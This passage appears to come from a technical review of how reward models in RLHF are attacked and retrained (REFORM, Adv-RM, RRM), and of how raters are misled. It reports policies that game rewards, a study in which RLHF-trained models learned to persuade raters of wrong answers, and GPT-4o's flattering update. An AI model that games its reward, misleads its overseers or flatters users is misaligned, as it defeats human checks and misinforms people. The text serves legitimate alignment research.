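To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model spoil good responses by padding them or by repeating, capitalizing or misspelling words. They measured how much less often the spoiled responses beat the rejected ones. On average, reward models trained with REFORM lost less accuracy than ordinary ones and those trained with RRM, though they did slightly worse on capitalization. The RRM training sets were about seven times as large.

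A few printed examples suggest that the correction can go too far, leading the reward model to reward padding when it should only tolerate it. Padding lowered one answer's score from 4.6 to −15.4 under the original reward model. Under what appears to be the retrained one, the padded version scored 4.5 and the plain version 3.8. Another answer's score rose from 3.4 to 8.8 when words were repeated. The spoiled versions also changed the wording of the prompt, so a different prompt offset may explain part of these increases.

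Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a policy won't learn such habits if its starting model doesn't have them, because training keeps the policy close to that model. This protection is limited, since training can make a rare kind of response common if the reward model scores it highly enough.

They also compared REFORM with two simpler ways to find misjudged responses. One used a language model to change the text at random, and the other used it to change a named quality, such as helpfulness. Both found over-scored versions of bad responses about as well as REFORM did, but failed to find under-scored versions of good ones. This failure was partly due to the instructions. To lower a good response's score, the second method instructed the language model to make it worse than the rejected one, but a response that really is worse deserves a low score. REFORM avoids this problem by drawing every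 token from the aligned model.

With the new reward models, best-of-16 sampling, PPO and DPO all produced answers that Gemini rated slightly less harmful, and the text was about as readable as before. But Pathmanathan and Huang stopped PPO training early, so the results don't show whether REFORM delays overoptimization.

### Training a policy to find over-scored responses

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to train a whole policy to write over-scored responses. Their method, Adv-RM, needs two reward models: the target, with score $r_1$, and another that serves as a check, with score $r_2$. They put both on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and reward the attacking policy as follows:

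$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the prompt. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12 in the experiments, and the penalty $C$ was 25. The attacking policy therefore does best with responses that the target scores above average and the other reward model scores very low.

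In the invented scores below, $\lambda = 10$, $C = 25$ and $T = 0.2$.

| Response | Target | Other reward model | Difference | Adv-RM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −8.0 |
| Excellent answer | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | −6.2 |
| Fluent answer that turns to nonsense halfway | 0.5 | −2.2 | 2.7 | 22.5 |
| Random letters | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 | −25.5 |

Rewarding the unweighted difference between the two reward models' scores would favor the excellent answer, which both models rate as good but to different degrees. The large weight on $r_2$ gives the half-nonsense answer the higher reward instead, and the threshold excludes text that both models score low.

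Bukharin and colleagues tested these choices in a simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They counted an attack as a success if the target scored the response above average but the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded on 93% of the training prompts. It succeeded on 16% with equal weights on the two reward models, and on none without the threshold.

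They keep a generated response only if the target scores it above the threshold and $r_1-\lambda r_2$ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its mean for ordinary responses. In the illustration, if that mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 9, the cutoff is 17.6 and only the half-nonsense answer passes.

Each over-scored response becomes the rejected response in a pair. The chosen response is an ordinary one that the target reward model scores above the prompt's average but below the over-scored response. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and then trained an attacking policy against it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

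### Human checks of the generated cases

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Each attack produced a pair of responses that the targeted model ranked one way, and four annotators judged whether the opposite ranking was right. They saw 50 samples per method and didn't know which method had produced them. Two language models also judged attacks.

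| Target reward model | People confirmed | DeepSeek-R1 confirmed | Llama 405B confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human confirmation rates for the two Nemotron models have standard errors of 5 to 6 points, and even 50 confirmations out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 94%. Still, the simpler attacks did far worse. People confirmed 13–20% of the cases from a program that swaps words for synonyms, and 18–24% of those from a policy trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

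Llama 405B missed most of the cases that people confirmed for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The text that caused Nemotron's scoring errors may also have caused Llama's. Llama's verdict also had to be the same with the responses in either order, so any inconsistency counted against the attack. A developer who used Llama to clean the training pairs would have thrown away many good ones.

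The attacks exposed a different weakness in each reward model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger Nemotron model to text without punctuation. Attacks transferred only weakly from one reward model to another, or not at all, so developers would probably have to generate new cases for each new reward model.

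### Disagreement between reward models as a sign of over-scoring

If two reward models disagree about a response, at least one is wrong, but whether this helps find over-scored responses depends on how much they disagree. In their simulation, Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data with different random seeds and measured the correlation between their disagreement and the gold reward. Across ordinary responses, the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. Across responses generated by Adv-RM, it was −0.70, so responses with more disagreement tended to be worse.

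When the target reward model scores an ordinary answer slightly higher than another reward model does, the target's score may be too high, or the other model's may be too low. Adv-RM selects responses that the target scores high and the other model scores very low. If the other model is usually right about such responses, a large disagreement means the target is over-scoring them.

Bukharin and colleagues conclude that developers can use large disagreements to find over-scored responses, but that penalizing all disagreement while training a policy may mostly add noise. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite a similar finding by Gleave and Irving (2022), who used disagreement to decide which comparisons people should label and found that it worked no better than choosing at random.

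A developer could look for under-scored responses by rewarding the attacking policy for responses that the target reward model scores low and the other reward model scores high. Adv-RM doesn't do this, and the labels would be harder to trust than those for over-scored responses. A high score from the other reward model is weaker evidence that a response is good than a low score is that it's bad, because bad responses are easy to produce and the other model also has exploitable errors.

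### Training stability and cost

Bukharin and colleagues trained policies against 8-billion-parameter reward models, some ordinary and some retrained with Adv-RM. Two language models and a large reward model judged the policies on 128 held-out prompts. By their judgments, policies trained with Adv-RM kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. In the simulation, Adv-RM raised the best gold reward only slightly, and its main benefit was that the gold reward fell less afterward.

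Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, and the difference could be due to chance. This is consistent with the stability result, because the benchmark contains few responses like those that Adv-RM generates. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have seen little benefit from the extra training.

Ordinary RLHF took 224 GPU hours in this setup, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each Adv-RM round trains another reward model and policy, so two rounds bring the total to 672 hours, three times as much. Developers who regularly collect human ratings may do better to stop training earlier and save the compute, since the best policy improved so little. The added stability is more useful to developers who can't easily tell when to stop.

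In the simulation, about 1,000 generated samples gave the best final policy, and using more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to the generated responses because they are too alike. A third round of attacks added hardly anything.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, create training pairs without generating any text. They take responses written for other prompts and label the pairs by three rules:

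- If both responses belong to the prompt, the human label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins.
- If neither does, the pair is a tie.

For the squeaky door, even "Doors can squeak for many reasons" therefore beats a beautifully formatted answer about pruning roses.

The aim is to stop the reward model from rewarding features unrelated to the prompt. In the original data, the chosen response was longer in about 60% of pairs, so a reward model could get about 60% right by picking the longer one. When a pair includes a response borrowed from another prompt, the response written for the prompt is the chosen one whatever its length, so picking the longer one no longer works. Relying on headings, emoji or stock phrases doesn't work either, and nobody has to list these features in advance.

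Borrowing the responses from two other prompts gives 14 extra pairs per original pair, eight with one borrowed response and six with two. Most are too easy to be useful, so Liu, Xiong and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the extra pairs and kept only the pairs where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

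| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The hard chat score rose substantially, but the reasoning score fell by 4 points. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features matter less in mathematics and coding, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a loss. The added pairs may have taught the reward model to give more weight to relevance and less to correctness, because in those pairs even a wrong answer to the prompt always ranks above an answer taken from another prompt.

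A policy trained with DPO on the new reward model's labels had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained on the ordinary reward model's labels. Its responses were also shorter, averaging 1,723 characters rather than 2,416. A language model judged these comparisons. Leaving the ties out of the training data lowered the win rate only to 51.7%, so nearly all the benefit came from the other borrowed pairs.

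In the Adv-RM experiments, RRM was competitive with Adv-RM, but policies trained with Adv-RM remained stable for longer. The two methods can be combined because they correct different errors. RRM targets features that raise the reward score whatever the prompt, while Adv-RM searches for any responses that the target reward model scores wrongly.

### How reliable the assumed labels are

All three methods save money by not asking people which response is better. Their labels depend on different assumptions, some of which developers have tested much better than others.

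| Generated response | Reason for the label | Reported check | How the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFORM, under-scored | An aligned model wrote it | Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 | The steering spoils the answer |
| REFORM, over-scored | A model trained on swapped labels wrote it | Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 | The answer is acceptable |
| Adv-RM, over-scored | Another reward model scores it very low | People, for attacks on three large reward models | The other reward model is wrong |
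| RRM, borrowed | It answers a different prompt | None | The response also suits this prompt |

The check on REFORM's labels measured only harmfulness, which is just part of what people care about in a response. Gemini and GPT-4 rated how harmful each generated response was, and a response kept its label if its rating stayed close to the original's. A harmless answer full of misspellings and broken words still counts as good by this standard. Some of the under-scored examples printed in the paper look like this, and ordinary users might well agree with their low scores. If so, training on them as good answers would create over-scored responses. Pathmanathan and Huang say developers could make the generated cases more reliable by having people label them, but they did not do this in their own experiments.

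A model trained on swapped labels doesn't always write bad answers. Many rejected responses in preference data are only slightly worse than the chosen ones, and another rater might have preferred them.

Adv-RM has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from people judging attacks on three large reward models. The retrained reward models were much smaller, and Bukharin and colleagues report no human check of the pairs used to retrain them. If people would confirm about 80% of those pairs, as they did for attacks on the two Nemotron models, around 200 of every 1,000 would have a wrong or doubtful label.

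Some of those errors could make the target less accurate. Suppose a curt, correct answer scores 0.9 with the target and −2.1 with the other reward model, which gives short answers low scores. With $\lambda = 10$, the answer's Adv-RM reward is 21.9, so it passes the filter in the illustration and becomes a rejected response. The target then learns to under-score an answer it had scored correctly.

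RRM's rule is usually safe, but it can fail for replies that suit many prompts, such as "Could you tell me a bit more about what you need?" It also assumes that the rejected response is at least acceptable, but a confident, false answer about opening hours might annoy a user more than an irrelevant recipe.

Developers can sometimes get labels without such assumptions. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a generator to alter correct reasoning steps so that they become wrong, and bases the training rewards on whether each altered step is valid. No such test exists for whether a reply is tactful or an explanation is clear. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses a weaker label for much of its training: a damaged copy of a response should not score higher than the original. That is nearly always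 true, and developers can use it without knowing how good the original was.

A human check of about 1,000 pairs is affordable. Skywork-Reward-V2 estimates a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per labeled pair, so three judgments of every pair would cost between $300 and $2,100. Checking only a random sample of 100 pairs would still measure an 80% confirmation rate to within about 8 percentage points.

### Errors that both reward models share

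Adv-RM can't find an over-scored response if both reward models overrate it. Suppose a confident but false answer scores 1.5 with the target reward model and 1.2 with the other. With $\lambda = 10$, the attacking policy gets a reward of −10.5 and learns to avoid such answers. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Shared errors are common because reward models often learn from similar data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining several reward models reduces the exploitation of errors but doesn't eliminate it, because all the models can make similar mistakes. Combining models from separate pretraining runs worked better than combining models that differed only in fine-tuning. A developer who uses Adv-RM should therefore choose a second reward model from a separate pretraining run, although the two models may still share errors.

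Afrin and Shihab prove that no amount of comparing reward models' scores can reveal a fully shared error. Write the score from model $j$ as

$$s_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is the error that all the models share, and $u_j$ is the error of model $j$ alone. If the quality were 1 point lower and the shared error 1 point higher, every score would be the same. The scores therefore can't distinguish a good response from a bad one that all the models overrate. That requires outside information, such as human ratings.

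The same reasoning shows why low disagreement is not a sign of safety. If the errors are independent and have mean 0, averaging $J$ reward models gives

$$\text{error variance}=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement is the variance of the models' scores around their average. Take two reward models with a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.2. Their average has an error variance of 1.1, but their expected disagreement is only 0.1. Two others with no shared error and an individual error variance of 2 disagree ten times as much, yet their average is slightly more accurate, with an error variance of 1.0. (The variances are invented.)

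A language-model judge doesn't fully solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab show that if a developer treats one judge's verdicts as the true quality, the judge's mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all the reward models. They recommend using two sources whose errors are independent, such as an answer key and a judge. For open-ended answers, which have no answer key, human ratings are the obvious substitute.

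### From generated cases to ordinary outputs

A reward model can learn to score every generated case correctly without its scores coming much closer to human ratings of the policy's outputs. Suppose it overrates text without punctuation by 3 points, and 0.1% of the policy's responses have no punctuation. Correcting the error narrows the average gap by only 0.003 points. But if further training would have raised the share of unpunctuated responses to 20%, the correction prevents an average gap of 0.6 points. The benefit depends on whether further training would have led the policy to exploit the error. The numbers in this example are invented because no study has measured them.

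Some evidence suggests that attacking policies and ordinary ones find different errors. When Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary policy for too long in their simulation, it often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting, while the attacking policy wrote gibberish and unpunctuated text. The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF also discourages such text. But policies trained with Adv-RM are more stable, which suggests that the two sets of errors overlap, or at least that correcting one helps with the other.

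Training against one kind of generated case often doesn't protect against others. Tamber and colleagues edited rejected responses step by step until they outscored the chosen ones. Without special training, a reward model failed on 93% of responses edited with simple typing errors and word swaps, and on 99% of those edited with plausible word substitutions. Training on the simple edits reduced these failure rates to 67% and 96%. Combining four kinds of training gave the broadest protection, but the model still failed on 97% of responses edited with plausible substitutions. High failure rates were to be expected because the attacks could use up to 512 steps, and fooling the trained models did take more edits.

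If an attack stops working after two rounds, the reward model may therefore still be vulnerable to other attacks. For example, Adv-RM's attacking policy searches readable text, but *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model ranked first on *RewardBench 2* can score gibberish above reference answers by GPT-5.

Tamber and colleagues also found little change on ordinary comparisons, where average accuracy went from 63.3% to 62.9% with the combined training. As with Adv-RM, the benefit appeared in the trained policies, though here it was small. A language-model judge preferred the policies trained with the more robust reward models in about 46% of comparisons and those trained with the ordinary reward model in 39–43%, with ties in the rest.

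A direct test would be to train one policy against the original reward model and another against the retrained one, then have people rate random outputs from both at several checkpoints. If generated cases help, the gap between converted scores and human ratings should widen more slowly with the retrained reward model. The REFORM, Adv-RM and RRM papers used language models, reward models and automatic measures to judge their trained policies, so this comparison has yet to be made with human ratings.

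## When the human rating is the one that is wrong

A reward model that matches human ratings perfectly has also learned the mistakes that raters share. Suppose someone asks whether boiling makes green potatoes safe to eat, and one answer is a confident yes. This answer is false because boiling doesn't destroy the toxin, but hurried raters give it an average of 4.4. A food chemist would give it 1.5, and its converted reward score is 2.1. (These numbers are invented.) A search for disagreement cases would list the answer as under-scored by 2.3 points, when it is over-scored by 0.6 relative to the chemist's rating.

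We can split the average rating from an unlimited pool of raters into the answer's quality $q$ and a bias $b$ that the raters share. The difference between one human rating $h$ and the converted score $m$ is then

$$h - m = (q-m) + b + \varepsilon$$

Having new people rate the answer again averages out the random noise $\varepsilon$ but not the bias $b$, which the new raters share. Here $q-m=-0.6$ and $b=2.9$. Retraining the reward model on the human ratings would close the gap by raising the score toward 4.4, and the policy would learn to give the false answer.

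A reward model trained on human judgments can still be right when raters are wrong, because it learns from many people's judgments, some of them more careful than others. Suppose exactly one of two answers is correct. Raters pick it with probability $a$, the reward model scores it higher with probability $c$, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the reward model is right is

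$$\frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a)+a(1-c)}$$

Suppose a reward model is right with probability $c=0.7$ when comparing two responses, and its errors are independent of the raters' errors. When the two disagree, the rater is wrong 37% of the time if raters are right on 80% of comparisons, and 66% of the time if they are right on 55%. If raters and the reward model fall for the same wrong answers, they agree, so a search for disagreements misses those errors.

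### What raters reward besides correctness

A confident tone makes raters less likely to notice factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality, marked errors and rated assertiveness. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive text. In cautious text, they reported more factual errors than in ordinary text, although the researchers found fewer.

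Rated quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complex language (0.53). These correlations don't show which caused which, since good answers may also sound more assured. The comparison of error counts is better evidence of bias, though the researchers who supplied the expert counts knew the hypothesis.

The best recent figures on formatting come from votes on a French website where people compare chatbots. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text went with 20% higher odds of winning among the lowest-rated models and 13.5% higher odds among the top-rated ones. The 13.5% increase would turn an even match into a 53% chance of winning. For lists, the odds rose by 14% in the bottom group and fell by 5% in the top group. Better models may simply structure their answers better, so *What Wins a Vote?* calls for an experiment that varies the presentation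 and keeps the content fixed. The same doubt applies to style effects in Elo-based corrections.

Evidence that people reward length for its own sake is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries by editing them, and other people usually preferred the edited version even if it was shorter. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) measured how much a language model's arguments changed people's plausibility ratings for answers. Longer arguments were associated with slightly lower changes in rating, for both correct and incorrect answers. In law, a longer answer may be better because it covers more exceptions. *JudgmentBench* (2026) therefore includes 300 comparisons in which the team regenerated the weaker answer to reverse which of the two was longer, then had returning annotators judge the pair. Developers could use the same design on their own data, but regenerating an answer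 may change more than its length.

### The 2024 experiment on misled raters

If raters have such weaknesses, a policy might learn to exploit them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a policy picked one of two answers to a question about a roughly 5,000-token passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a policy wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

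The team trained two question-answering policies, one against a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments and the other against one based on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming policy was rewarded for passing the two simplest of a problem's tests, which imitated how raters check code. That reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between raters.

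Raters then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Correctness hardly changed, but approval rose.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
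| Two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters judged the policy's outputs less accurately than chance after it was trained on judgments of arguments. They hadn't become careless, since on programming tasks they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's outputs and wrote slightly more tests. Wrong programs from the trained policy often passed all of a rater's three to five tests, while wrong programs from the original policy usually failed the first. In question answering, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

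Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and questioned the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the question-answering policy saw only the first few hundred tokens of each story during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

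A rerun of the Chatbot Arena setting used full stories for both models, a newer language model, and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference. In the programming task, the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the prompts.

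*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that a reward model without the passage represents a rater who has no time to check a long article. They stand by their claim that the misleading behavior was unintended.

The measurements of human error still stand, since nobody has repeated the human study or rerun the other two settings. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has effects of this size. It shows what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and the policy can gain reward only by being persuasive. The developer should therefore check that the raters and the reward model both have the evidence needed to judge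 correctly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' approval also misled OpenAI about a product. In late April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the existing reward signal matched the behavior OpenAI wanted more closely than the new user ratings did.

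Before release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' ratings and later called this the wrong decision. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

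Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. The account is OpenAI's own early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, in 76.2% of the datasets checked, a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Users complained about the model's overfamiliar manner, and employees noticed the mentions of creatures. In this case human complaints exposed an error in the reward, whereas with GPT-4o the human ratings had helped cause the problem.

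OpenAI has since reported that sycophancy fell by more than two thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 is half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. Both figures are self-reported, and a different measure of sycophancy could give different reductions.

### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

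*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how raters' preference for agreement gets into a policy. If raters favor replies that endorse a user's false belief over replies that correct it, Bradley–Terry training gives the agreeing replies higher scores. Policy training then makes them more common.

To see how often this happens, the team took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they instructed a language model to write 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. As N rose, best-of-N sampling produced more agreement on those questions and less on the others. The team didn't collect new human ratings, so the test doesn't show how much of the problem came from raters and how much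 from reward models failing to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\mid y\text{ agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\mid y\text{ corrects}\big]}\right\}$$

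where the averages are over the starting model's replies. As an illustration, let half of those replies correct the user and all score 0.7. Of the agreeing replies, half score 1 and half score 0, so agreement scores lower on average. But with $\beta=0.1$, the few highest scores dominate, and the optimal policy agrees with the user 91% of the time. A penalty of 0.23 brings this back to 50%.

The penalty doesn't reduce sycophancy below the starting model's level. It also requires knowing that the user is wrong and having a program that recognizes both direct and indirect agreement. The team proved that the penalty is the smallest adequate correction but didn't train a policy with it.

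### How to decide a disputed case

Where a task has a checkable answer, a developer can use an answer key or a set of tests to overrule the raters with almost no work per case, though writing good tests takes effort. The programming benchmark averaged 34 tests per problem, while raters in a pilot study wrote 2.4. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled raters far less often. Most chatbot requests can't be checked this way, but a developer can mix some checkable questions into ordinary rating work. If raters see 200 wrong answers to these questions, the share they accept has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

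Tools help when raters can look up the facts. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, labels improved the reward model far more when annotators could use a search engine and run code, at an estimated cost of less than a dollar per pair. Raters with tools still make mistakes, though. The programming raters could run the code but accepted 48% of the trained policy's wrong programs.

Giving raters enough time to read long material greatly increases the labor required. At 250 words a minute, reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes. The question-answering dataset used three to five unhurried readers to settle each question, which would take 45 to 75 minutes in total for a passage of this length, instead of three minutes. The benefit of the extra time is uncertain because the experiment didn't have the same raters judge the same outputs with and without a time limit. Paying for better work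 is not an obvious substitute. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), bonuses for the best performers barely changed how well annotators corrected labels suggested by an AI system. The annotators also showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors to save themselves work, which is a reason not to show them an AI system's judgment first.

Expert raters can catch what others miss, but their time limits how many cases they can check. Hosking and colleagues did catch what crowdworkers missed in assertive text, but they checked only a subset of the 1,500 outputs that the crowdworkers annotated. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers settled most of their disagreements through discussion, though agreement doesn't prove that they were right. It may also help to choose a rater who didn't write the prompt. Shapira and colleagues suspect that prompt writers favor replies that share their misconceptions, but they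 haven't tested this.

Written criteria take some preparation for each kind of request. In the Skywork project, notes on what a good answer should contain helped much less than the tools did. Criteria also don't stop a general impression from affecting each judgment. Hosking and colleagues gave crowdworkers definitions of ten kinds of error and told them to judge factual accuracy independently of the request. The crowdworkers still marked answers as less factual when those answers were paired with the wrong prompt.

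A sensible order is to use a test where one exists, give raters tools and criteria for the remaining factual disputes, and save experts for cases that are still unclear or could do serious harm.

### Preference as the target or as evidence

Deciding that raters were wrong assumes a standard other than their preference. One view is that no such standard exists, because the purpose of RLHF is to give people what they prefer. On this view, which of two condolence notes is warmer depends only on how people respond to them, and a developer who overrules raters may just be imposing personal taste. Some users loved GPT-4o despite its flattery. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much* (Schechner, 2026) describes one who cried on learning that the company planned to retire it.

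The other view treats a preference as fallible evidence of quality. People who approve a false answer usually wanted a true one, and would change their rating if they learned the truth. On this view, copying their first rating fails them. But a developer who takes this view has to choose whose judgment is better evidence, and could dismiss any inconvenient rating as a mistake.

The two views lead to different training data:

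| Disputed case | If preference is the target | If preference is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters like a confident false answer with a low reward score | Add it as under-scored | Check it, then pair it as the rejected response with a true answer |
| Raters prefer the copy with more bold text | Train on their choice | Treat the pair as a tie unless the bold text helps readers |
| Users like a flattering reply that experts think harmful | Train on the users' ratings | Follow the experts, or leave the case out |
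| Raters prefer the warmer of two condolence notes | Train on their choice | Train on their choice |

Much of the conflict disappears if the target is what people would prefer with better information. The first case then has the same answer as under the evidence view. The answer to the third depends on how users would later feel about the flattery, which a thumbs-up at the end of a reply can't measure. OpenAI moved in this direction after the GPT-4o episode, when it said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

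Developers have a strong case for overruling raters on factual errors, because an outside check can show who was right. To overrule them on tone and style, developers should require much better evidence, such as users changing their own minds after a week. Unresolved cases are best left out of training, since either label could teach the reward model a mistake.

Correcting raters' mistakes can widen the measured gap between reward-model scores and human ratings. If retraining lowers the potato answer's score from 2.1 to the chemist's 1.5, the gap from the raters' average grows from 2.3 to 2.9, even though the score is now right. A developer who corrects labels therefore needs to measure the gap on a random sample of outputs twice, once against ordinary ratings and once against checked ratings.
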